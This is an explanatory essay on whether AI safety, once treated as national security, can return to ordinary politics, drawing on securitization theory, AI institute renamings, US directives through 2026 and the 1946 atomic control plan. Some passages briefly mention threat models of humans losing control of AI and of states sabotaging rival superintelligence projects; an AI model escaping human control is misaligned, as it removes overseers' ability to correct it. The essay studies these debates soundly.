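# Can AI safety be moved out of national security framing once it is in?

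## What it means to treat an issue as national security

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend. It includes technical work on the systems and the rules that governments and companies set for building, testing and releasing them.

A government can deal with harm from AI by regulating AI roughly as it regulates medicines or aircraft, with published standards, inspectors and courts. It can also treat AI as a matter of national security, much as it treats a hostile army or a spy ring. Different officials then make the decisions, more of the relevant knowledge becomes secret, and other laws apply. Scholars of international relations call the move into security treatment securitization, and the move back to ordinary politics, law or administration desecuritization.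 They disagree about what security treatment consists of, and how hard it is to move back depends a good deal on that.

### Security as a declaration

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver argued that calling a problem a security problem makes it one. He treated this as a speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that does something instead of describing something, such as a promise, a bet or the naming of a ship. When a representative of the state calls a development a matter of security, the speaker claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

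Calling an issue a matter of national security has force because the state's survival is supposedly at stake. If a state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, its other political questions no longer matter, so a threat to its survival takes priority over them and overrides the usual limits on government. Wæver took this logic from war. Entering a war is a political decision, but a state that has entered one must do what fighting requires or lose. Leaders can apply the same logic to economics or ecology by saying that defeat there would also end the country's independence.

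Whoever is entitled to declare an issue a security problem has a great deal of power. Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and he compared pressing unwanted change on elites to playing against an opponent who can rewrite the rules mid-game.

Three years later, Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method for studying cases in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews its concepts and how later scholars used them. A securitizing actor, usually a political leader, presents something as a threat to the survival of a referent object, which in the classic case is a state. If an audience accepts the claim, extraordinary measures follow that would have been out of bounds before.

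The audience was effectively a later addition, since in 1995 Wæver let elites settle among themselves what counted as a security issue. It remains the weakest part of the scheme. Wæver has conceded that the term "audience" needs a better definition, and it is unclear whose acceptance counts or how much of it is needed. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point to Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair, then prime minister, never won over public opinion, but he won the vote he needed in Parliament. So the audience that matters may be quite small. For a technical subject that few voters follow, a legislature or even a few ministers might be enough.

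### Security as routine

Other scholars doubted that issues become security matters mainly through declarations. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objected that the Copenhagen School considered only the speech of dominant actors, the moment when they intervene and the naming of threats. The Paris School, a group associated with the French scholar Didier Bigo, built a rival account from what this focus leaves out.

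On the Paris account, issues come to be treated as security matters through the daily work of police, border guards, customs officers, intelligence staff and the companies that supply them with data. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues, 2010) stresses that these professionals often do not speak of emergency at all, but present what they do as the natural order of things. Nobody needs to plan this result. Officials draw new subjects into their work as they compete for missions and carry habits and technologies from one field into another.

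The most telling example from Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues is the use of soldiers at home. Over the nineteenth century, most Western countries came to leave crime and public order to the police and keep the army for enemies abroad, though never completely. Since the 1970s that division has eroded, and many governments now use troops against terrorism at home, usually on the grounds that the threat is exceptional. Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues argue that ending such a deployment cannot simply restore the earlier arrangement, because by the time the exceptional period is over, the professions have reorganised around the new task and the line between a criminal and an enemy has blurred.

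Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, thinks that each school explains only half of the process. Looking only at declarations misses gradual intensification, because an issue is then either a security matter or not, while looking only at routine makes sudden turns hard to explain. He suggests that declarations and routine can work in sequence. A speech at a critical juncture may put a country on a path, and repetition by officials then "locks in" the arrangement. The practices can also come first, with a speech later used to legitimise them.

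The difference matters to anyone who wants to reverse the process. A leader can drop a line from a speech, and a successor who never used it has nothing to retract. An agency is harder to undo because it has a budget, staff with clearances, files it may not share and powers that only a new statute can remove, and its employees will tend to believe in their work. Lock-in means this build-up of institutions, money, secrets and habits. If the Copenhagen School is mostly right about a given issue, changing the political language may be enough to return it to ordinary politics, but if the Paris School is mostly right, the offices could carry on even after the language had changed completely.

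Declarations can be awkward to withdraw, however, and heavy institutions can fall quickly. The Danish scholar Lene Hansen (2012) explains the difficulty with declarations in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*. A minister who announces that an issue is no longer a threat is still talking about it in terms of threat. No speech act of declaring something safe mirrors the act of declaring it dangerous, so withdrawing a declaration means talking about the issue in other terms until the old ones fall out of use. As for institutions, the communist governments of Eastern Europe had police and, in the last resort, Soviet tanks to enforce their declarations. In Wæver's reading, they collapsed in 1989 because the elites themselves stopped believing, and nobody was willing to step forward and call the country to order when the final crisis came. This is an exception to the rule that institutions outlast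 words, although it took the fall of whole regimes to produce it.

### One danger, three descriptions

Security treatment also varies with who is thought to be in danger. Suppose a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable current general-purpose AI models, could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen.

An official who treats an AI model's danger as a national security issue says that a hostile state or terrorists might turn the model against the country. The obvious measures are then to keep the model out of foreign hands, keep the test results secret and stay ahead of rival states.

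In a humanity framing of the same model, the referent object is everyone, because a pandemic would not stop at a border and the danger would be the same whichever country's company had built the system. Scholars call this macrosecuritization with humanity as the referent object, and Nathan Sears has compared the outcomes of several historical attempts at it. The measures may be just as drastic, such as a worldwide prohibition, but they cannot work without the rival state's cooperation.

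This framing may be unstable. In 1995 Wæver argued that "security" had no settled meaning beyond the state, because there was a long tradition of thought and practice about national security and nothing comparable for individuals or for the world. He and Buzan later studied security claims on a scale larger than the single state, but the word still brings to mind defence against an attacker, with the state as defender. Someone who raises an alarm on behalf of humanity may therefore find that the officials who respond have only national tools.

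The same danger can also be treated as a matter of ordinary risk regulation. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates threats from risks by the kind of cause. Threat politics targets the direct cause of harm, which in the example is the attacker. Risk politics targets the conditions that make the harm possible, such as a developer releasing a model without testing it, a firm synthesising DNA without checking who ordered it, or a health service being slow to notice an outbreak. Corry calls turning an issue into a question of risk "riskification". It doesn't require an enemy, and it tends to lead to long-term precautions like testing duties and incident reports.

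Corry argued that risk politics is distinct from security politics, with advantages and dangers of its own. He was answering writers who held that risk is simply the new security, a way of making exceptional measures permanent and extending them to merely hypothetical dangers. He developed his argument for climate change, but the suspicion he was answering is worth keeping in mind for other issues. If intelligence officers ran a licensing office in secret, for example, it would be risk regulation in little more than name. Morsut and Engen, in *Interfacing Risk Logic, Riskification, and Risk Governance*, distinguish riskification, which concerns how people construct an issue as a risk, from risk governance, a more realist approach to risks and the tools for dealing with them.

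### Four ways out

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined desecuritization as a shift from emergency mode into "the normal bargaining process of the political sphere", and they preferred it as a long-run aim. The idea came out of the Cold War. Wæver, whose slogan was "less security, more politics", wanted to know how people in Eastern Europe could change their societies without giving their rulers a pretext for a crackdown. He found an answer in détente, the easing of relations between the blocs in the 1970s and 1980s. West German leaders had reasoned that they had to stabilise the status quo before they could overcome it. A regime that felt less threatened from outside would have fewer excuses for treating human rights or foreign contacts as matters of survival.

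Hansen read through the studies that later scholars had made of such exits and sorted them into four forms.

- *Stabilization*: the parties keep their quarrel but recognise each other and conduct it in calmer terms, as East and West did during détente.
- *Replacement*: one issue leaves security treatment as another enters, as when Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran improved while northern Iraq became the new security concern.
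- *Rearticulation*: a political settlement deals with the grievance behind the threat, as a referendum in 1920 and later minority policies did on the Danish-German border.
- *Silencing*: an issue or a group drops out of the discussion with nothing settled, as when peacebuilders in Sierra Leone classed female ex-soldiers as victims and directed the reintegration money to the men.

These are ideal types, and a real case can combine several. They differ in how secure the exit is. After stabilization the conflict still looms in the background, so the issue can return to security treatment (re-entry). Hansen's example is Hungarian minorities abroad. European pressure had helped to quiet that dispute, but Hungary and Slovakia fell out again in early 2011 when Hungary gave citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries. Rearticulation goes deepest, but politicians can draw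 on history to reopen even a settled conflict. Whether replacement can be avoided is disputed. Andreas Behnke, drawing on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, holds that a political community needs an enemy and will find a new one whenever an old one fades. Hansen does not try to settle this, but the Danish-German border, where neither minority turned to new security claims, shows at least that a particular dispute can end without a substitute.

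Silencing fits the theory worst because it ends political argument about an issue along with its security treatment. The other forms move the issue into some kind of political argument, or at least leave room for one. Silencing left the women in Sierra Leone worse off, so taking an issue out of security treatment doesn't guarantee that it will be treated better.

### Four questions for placing an issue

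Bourbeau's objection to the all-or-nothing view suggests that it would help to measure how far an issue is treated as national security. *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory text from E-International Relations, examines any security claim by whom it protects, from what, and who does the protecting. Four similar but slightly more concrete questions can show where an issue falls: who decides, what may be published, which law applies, and who is being protected from whom. The table applies them to an issue treated heavily as security, one treated outside that framework, and a mixed case.

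| | Dissent in Cold War Eastern Europe | Road safety | Migration into western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The party leadership and its police | Transport ministries, legislatures and courts | Legislatures and immigration officials, along with police, border guards and intelligence services |
| What may be published? | What the censors allow | Nearly everything, including accident figures and crash tests | Most of the debate, but not the methods of surveillance |
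| Which law applies? | Whatever the leadership finds necessary | Traffic law and product liability | Mostly ordinary immigration and asylum law |
| Who is being protected from whom? | The regime from its own citizens and from Western influence | Everyone on the road from error and bad design | In the security version, the nation from outsiders |

Dissent gets a security answer on every row of the table. Road safety gets none, although road accidents kill far more people than most things that governments call security threats. Migration falls in between. Some European governments have presented migrants as a danger to national cohesion, culture and welfare systems, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note, and the security professions have actively taken up the subject. Yet parliaments still debate it in public and courts still hear appeals. An issue like this can change on one row and stay the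 same on the others. For example, a government might publish more about border surveillance without changing who carries it out, or put the work under ordinary law while still describing migrants as a threat.

### Whether the threat is real

The main objection to securitization theory is that it neglects whether the threat exists. If a foreign army is crossing the border, the speech announcing it seems the wrong thing to study. Some scholars in the field share this concern. *Concepts of politics in securitization studies* (Gad and Petersen, 2011), which surveyed 83 journal articles on the theory, cites Thierry Balzacq's criticism that the Copenhagen School is "excessively relativist" and pays too little attention to forms of power other than talk.

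Wæver never claimed that security is only a matter of words. A state facing a hostile army needs adequate forces to resist it, whatever its leaders say. He separates how serious a problem is from whether to treat it as a security issue. Environmental damage usually has no hostile will behind it, and he grants that this makes it no less serious, but he doubts that institutions built around contests between hostile wills are the right ones to handle it. This distinction seems correct as far as it goes, and it also applies to AI. Someone can believe that advanced AI might kill a great many people and still think that defence ministries should not run the response.

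Anyone using securitization theory still has to assess the danger itself. Bigo, writing in *Foucault Studies*, groups alarm about AI replacing the human species with other catastrophic threats that in his view prolong existing practices of power and even make them worse. He may be right about who gains from the alarm, but it could serve the interests of security agencies and still be accurate about what AI systems can do. The Copenhagen account also lacks a rule for deciding when emergency measures are warranted, a gap that Rita Floyd has tried to fill with conditions for justified securitization and desecuritization. If a danger is real and moves faster than a legislature can, keeping it in ordinary politics has drawbacks too, and estimating how serious they are takes evidence about the danger.

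## How AI safety came to be treated as national security

In November 2023 the British and US governments each set up an AI Safety Institute to gather evidence of that kind about AI. Britain also hosted the first AI Safety Summit that month, at Bletchley Park. According to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Japan, Canada and South Korea then announced their own institutes, and in autumn 2024 the United States organised an international network that also included Australia, France and the European Union.

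### Civilian bodies with security work inside them

The first two AI safety institutes were in civilian departments, not in a defence ministry or an intelligence service. The British one was part of the science ministry, and the American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, framing its work as serving both the nation and humanity. The institute would assess whether AI systems had abilities that help criminals or weapon-makers, how they affected society through problems such as bias and manipulation, how strong their safeguards were, and whether people might lose control of them. It was not a regulator and had no say over whether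 a company released a model. Ministers put both safety and security in scope from the start, and argued for a state body partly on the grounds that only governments could run tests that draw on very sensitive knowledge.

Security talk about AI also predates the institutes. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts from officials, technical experts and the press. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. Militarization made up 10.7% of the codings in that report and regulation 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the proportions were 1.6% and 20.3%. Washington was thus using the language of both threat and risk, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an agency's mandate partly explains which it chose.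 Their sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show which language was becoming more common.

AI safety and national security came together on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute's unclassified tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and "system autonomy", and where appropriate also discrimination, privacy and free expression. Other agencies would run the classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, had 120 days to develop tests of AI models' ability to help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, was to test the models for knowledge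 of nuclear and radiological weapons.

NSM-25 left a civilian agency in the lead, but the institute now had to report to the president at least once a year through the national security adviser, and some of the testing would be classified. No one declared an emergency to make these changes, so they fit the Paris School's account better than the Copenhagen School's.

### Two new names

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the interior ministry, and would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of frontier models. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of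 speech.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That is only partly right, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to test. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the department would deal with bias. He added that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from misuse, and that the government must not ignore this.

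This letter answers part of what worried safety advocates. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) complained that every harm on the institute's new list had a clear perpetrator, as if an aviation inspector checked who was flying the aircraft but not the aircraft itself. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treated the link with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military use of frontier AI. That reading goes beyond the government's announcement, which described the link as a way of assessing risks. However, a laboratory that studies what a model can do for an attacker will also learn what it could do for its own side.

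In July 2026 the UK prime minister broke up the science ministry. Under the government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. The same reorganisation moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens business deals for security risks, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. This does not look like a handover to the security services. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and does not mention criminals or rival states.

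The American institute also lost the word "safety" from its name, but for a different reason. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that censorship and regulation had long been imposed "under the guise of national security".

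Yet the remit he announced was more adversarial than the old one. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in foreign models, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", with cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the examples. System autonomy and civil rights, both in NSM-25, were missing from the list. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the unclassified testing. MacKenzie welcomed CAISI as the institute's core mission under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's response.

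Kraus sees both renamings as part of a broader retreat from AI safety. The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", and at a summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety". If Kraus is right, governments were losing interest in AI's dangers generally in 2025, and the parts they could describe as security survived best. On this account, security officials did not take over a thriving safety agenda.

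### A prediction and the people it suited

Two widely read essays took for granted that the security services would have a leading role. One was "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that AI might match human researchers within a few years and then quickly surpass them, that the United States had to stay ahead of China and prevent the theft of its models, and that the government would eventually run the most advanced AI development itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay's framing as national because Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the "free world", led by the United States, from rivals such as China. Most of the technical statements they studied presented humanity as what needed protection.

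"Superintelligence Strategy" followed in March 2025. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had just won a large defence contract. They reasoned by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might dominate the others or lose control of it, so its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. If every great power knows this, none can safely race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore advised against a crash government programme, which would invite attack. They disagreed with Aschenbrenner about what to do but shared his assumption that defence and intelligence agencies would be central.

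Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* challenged that assumption a week later. He treated securitisation as a spectrum, with the wartime atomic bomb project at one end and the internet near the other, and he thought AI had not moved far toward the bomb project's end. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. The Pentagon showed no sign of recruiting leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses.

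Leicht also saw good reasons for things to stay that way. The atomic bomb might never have existed without state money and direction, but private investors were already paying for AI, and competition between companies was pushing it forward. A takeover would cost a great deal, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted less government. So why did so many people predict one? Some were honestly worried, he allowed, but several groups also stood to gain:

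- Leading developers could use a close relationship with the government, and expensive security measures, to keep out newer competitors.
- Defence contractors could expect long-lasting contracts, and investors who liked the sound of them.
- Safety advocates needed Republican support, and Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one more reliable.

The prediction then becomes self-fulfilling. When prominent people announce that the security services will get involved, think tanks and officials recast their proposals to fit. Money and drafting time go to those proposals, and the expected framework gradually becomes the actual one without anyone having decided whether it is a good idea. Leicht thought this was urgent because he believed the resulting lock-in would be irreversible.

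The motive he ascribes to safety advocates is the easiest of the three to document. Kraus describes a common Republican belief that "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards aligned with "Biden-era censorship". Anyone lobbying that audience had reason to talk about pathogens and China. They could have done so sincerely, because measures taken for national reasons can protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that screens DNA orders more strictly because it fears attacks on itself, and so makes such attacks harder everywhere. They expect this overlap between national and global interests to shrink if governments start to care more about beating a rival than about the danger from AI itself.

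The developers' motive is more doubtful. Leicht's argument depends on security treatment helping the leading companies, but in 2026 such treatment harmed one of them.

### What happened in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that the cyber abilities of its new model, Mythos, were too dangerous for a normal release. The company set up Project Glasswing, which gave people defending computer systems controlled access to the model to give them a head start on attackers (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). Hersman writes that Mythos "galvanized the national security community" around the misuse of AI, including by well-resourced states, and led to new directives and structures. On 12 June the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5, until the end of the month.

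In Wæver's scheme, a representative of the state declares the threat, but here a private company, Anthropic, raised the alarm about its own product, and officials were the audience. Anthropic did not control what the officials did next, and it disputed the June order. Hersman compares the episode to a pickup game in which government and industry made up the rules as they went, without agreeing on the facts. She expects the next alarm to be about biology, where the two sides have no established channels for sharing information and the relevant intelligence is highly classified.

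The written directives also changed. Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. The White House justified this in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), on the grounds that the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Biden had addressed his memorandum to the commerce secretary, among many others, and had put the civilian institute in charge of unclassified safety testing. Trump did not address his to the commerce secretary, and it contains no similar assignment.

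NSPM-11 also brings the developers closer to the security agencies. The NSA and other agencies are to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced models from theft. The agencies may help vet the companies' staff, stage joint mock attacks on their systems and offer technical support like that given to defence contractors. A classified annex was to follow within 90 days. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the two June directives as a shift to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which companies had a relatively free hand. "Custodial" fits the partnerships, but most of NSPM-11 concerns how quickly the government can put AI to use, and it does not place commercial AI in general under military direction.

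On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it and that its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that Clayton and Ferguson lead it together. In both accounts, the director of national intelligence has a leading role in coordinating federal AI policy, alongside an official whose agency enforces consumer protection and competition law. The group is to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, and its stated purpose is American leadership in AI and the interests of all Americans. Days earlier, Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary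 accord to police themselves.

Leicht's claim that little had happened holds up fairly well if securitization is measured by ownership and money, since private companies still build the frontier models. But he also counted any transfer of decisions from civilian to security officials as securitization, and by that measure the United States moved a long way in 2026. He had written that an external shock could easily outweigh the obstacles he listed, and Mythos was such a shock.

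His explanation is harder to test. Mythos's cyber abilities were a cause for alarm independent of the talk about securitization, and the people who predicted a larger role for the security services may simply have been right about where AI was going. Still, the earlier talk may have influenced who responded. If Washington had built a product-safety regulator, it could also have handled a model that finds weaknesses in widely used software. But by the spring of 2026, officials had been hearing for two years that such a model would be a matter for the security services.

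### China and the European Union

China's government was describing AI in security terms well before Bletchley. Its 2017 national AI plan called the technology a new focus of international competition. In a 2021 study, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government was securitizing AI mainly to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its development. He linked this to a long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology and to the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power. He also warned that it could backfire by encouraging an inward-looking nationalism that would hold the industry back.

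Controls came later, and many of them protect the political order. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could sway opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules also forbid output that incites people to subvert the state. More recently, Chinese leaders have also spoken about dangers from the technology itself. At a meeting of the party leadership in April 2025, Xi Jinping called the risks of AI unprecedented and said it had to remain safe, reliable and controllable. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added provisions on AI ethics and the monitoring of AI risks.

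Chinese texts on the subject need careful reading because Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy points out. A Chinese institute could not have changed its name from "safety" to "security" as the British one did. Institutions are a better guide than vocabulary, but the evidence from them is mixed. The state tightly controls what AI systems may tell the public. But Leicht's impression in early 2025 was that, in AI development, the party treated companies much as it treated carmakers, with strategic funding and high-level attention, and controlled them far less closely than its military contractors.

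The European Union has gone the least far in treating AI safety as national security. Its AI Act of 2024 treats AI largely as a matter of product safety and fundamental rights, and exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the European Commission has no army or intelligence service that could take over AI safety. Pressure on European AI rules has come mostly from economic policy. Kraus describes how France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and how the Commission withdrew a planned law on AI liability in 2025.

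The answers to the four questions at the end of 2026 are therefore uneven, both between the four governments and within each of them.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The White House, with a growing role for intelligence and defence officials; the Commerce Department still has a testing centre | The Cabinet Office, with security agencies and the interior ministry as partners | The European Commission and national regulators | The party leadership, the internet regulator and economic ministries |
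| What may be published? | Unclassified test results and companies' own reports, but not classified tests or annexes | Much of the institute's research, but not tests that draw on secret knowledge | Summaries that the AI Act requires; technical files stay confidential | Rules and technical standards, within the limits of censorship |
| Which law applies? | Presidential directives, export controls, voluntary agreements and state laws | Mostly ordinary law; the institute began without regulatory powers | The AI Act, which exempts military and national security uses | Cybersecurity law and rules for AI services |
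| Who is being protected from whom? | The country from rival states and malicious users | Citizens and allies from criminals and hostile states, and to some extent from the models themselves | People in the EU from faulty or abusive systems | The political order from subversion, the country from dependence on foreign technology, and increasingly the public from AI itself |

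## Why security treatment lasts, and what the atomic bomb shows

Leicht opposed securitizing AI partly because he thought nobody could reverse it later. He expected that by then some information would be privileged, some companies would have gained a protected position through defence contracts, and the Pentagon would have another budget item to defend. These are good reasons to expect reversal to be slow and difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible, and Leicht himself goes from "irreversible" to "very hard" within two sentences. How hard it would be depends on how each of these mechanisms works, and on two he leaves out, which are laws with no end date and the fear that a rival would not do the same.

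### How an arrangement holds

An official who classifies a test result also decides who can argue about it. Outside experts can doubt that a model is dangerous, but the government can answer that they haven't seen what it can really do. Leicht expects this to weaken both expert advice and democratic oversight. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that people who work with a technology every day can check alarming claims against what they have seen, while people without that experience put up little resistance. If the most capable models required a security clearance to use, fewer people would be able to notice that a danger had passed. Career incentives also favor secrecy, since officials may lose their jobs for releasing something harmful but rarely face consequences for withholding something harmless.

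Yet secrecy is the reversible choice, because a government can release a secret file at any time but cannot take back one it has published. Officials who are unsure whether to release a file therefore have a defensible reason to wait, and that reason can still apply decades later.

Contractors and budgets help security treatment last in more familiar ways. A defence contractor that has shut out newer competitors also employs people in particular districts, whose representatives vote on the contracts. Inside government, an agency has to justify a new programme once, and after that anyone who wants to cut it has to make the case. Contracts do run out, and governments do shrink their defence budgets after wars. But contractors and agencies notice a proposed cut at once, while the people who would gain from it may barely follow the subject.

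Security laws often outlast the events that prompted them because they continue without anyone having to act. During both world wars, Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and in 1951 it made the power permanent. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Repealing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's consent. If a law has an expiry date, its supporters have to find a majority to keep it.

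Fear of a rival can keep security treatment in place even if a government has removed every domestic obstacle to ending it. A leader who gives up a security programme while the other side keeps its own will look reckless, and may in fact be so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security turn a choice with several reasonable answers into a yes-or-no question about the country's survival, which makes the argument against regulation almost irresistible. Companies had adopted this way of arguing by 2025. Amazon, for example, wrote in its comments on the federal AI Action Plan that "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve the country's economic and security interests. Secrecy makes the fear worse because neither side can see whether the other has slowed down, so each plans for the possibility that it has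 not.

### The plan to take the bomb out of national hands

The atomic bomb is the precedent people in this debate cite most often. All of these mechanisms applied to it, though at different times.

The United States started its atomic project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that the Germans were nowhere near one, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left because of this evidence. According to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*, others stayed but foresaw an arms race with ever more destructive weapons, and some were arguing for world government control of nuclear energy before the first test.

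For a few months this was close to official policy. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and keep atomic energy for peaceful uses. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired the committee that had to produce the American position. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, developed most of the committee's ideas. The board's most influential member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

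In what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the board proposed taking dangerous atomic work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would keep only safer activities, such as research with small reactors. The board rejected the obvious alternative, a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors, because atomic power requires much the same mines, refineries and reactors as weapons. Inspectors would have to guess at the purpose of lawful work while governments with secrets to keep resisted them. Under the board's plan, inspection would be much easier because any national uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would alert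 all the others and would still need time to convert them to making weapons.

The board treated atomic energy in any nation's hands as the danger, and all of humanity as what needed protection. Few governments have expressed the idea of protecting humanity in such practical terms.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that violators must face certain punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing ones first, and setting up controls later. On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at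 Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the commission approved the American position by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted it.

Each government had asked the other to go first. Fear of going first was nearly the whole obstacle in 1946, since money and contractors had not yet had time to matter. The United States had around nine bombs, and DuPont, which had built and run the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, left that year because it did not want to be in the weapons business. Secrecy mattered more on the Soviet side, where foreign-run plants and surveys of uranium deposits would have opened up a closed country.

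Lilienthal's milder version would probably have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and spies were supplying it with American designs. So the plan's failure is weak evidence that better language in Washington could have saved it, but it does show how hard it is to agree on the order of steps when one side already has the weapon.

### Secret from birth

Congress was making it a crime to share atomic knowledge while Baruch was offering to share it in stages. Scientists had spent the previous winter lobbying against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large part in running atomic energy in peacetime, and they won. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with Lilienthal as its first chairman.

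They lost the argument about information. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and senators rewrote the relevant part of the bill, changing its title from "dissemination" of information to "control". The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, unless the commission decided to release it. Restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, without an official having to classify it, so people later called it "born secret". The definition made no exception for a private citizen who worked something out alone. Disclosing restricted data with intent to harm the United States could be punished by death. The Act also barred exchanges of information with other countries, even on industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective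 international safeguards existed.

The 1946 law thus moved control of atomic energy towards civilian government while tightening restrictions on what could be published. Judged only by whether soldiers or civilians were in charge, it would have looked like a success for ordinary politics. AI could likewise stay under security treatment with a civilian agency in charge, if most of what the agency knew were secret.

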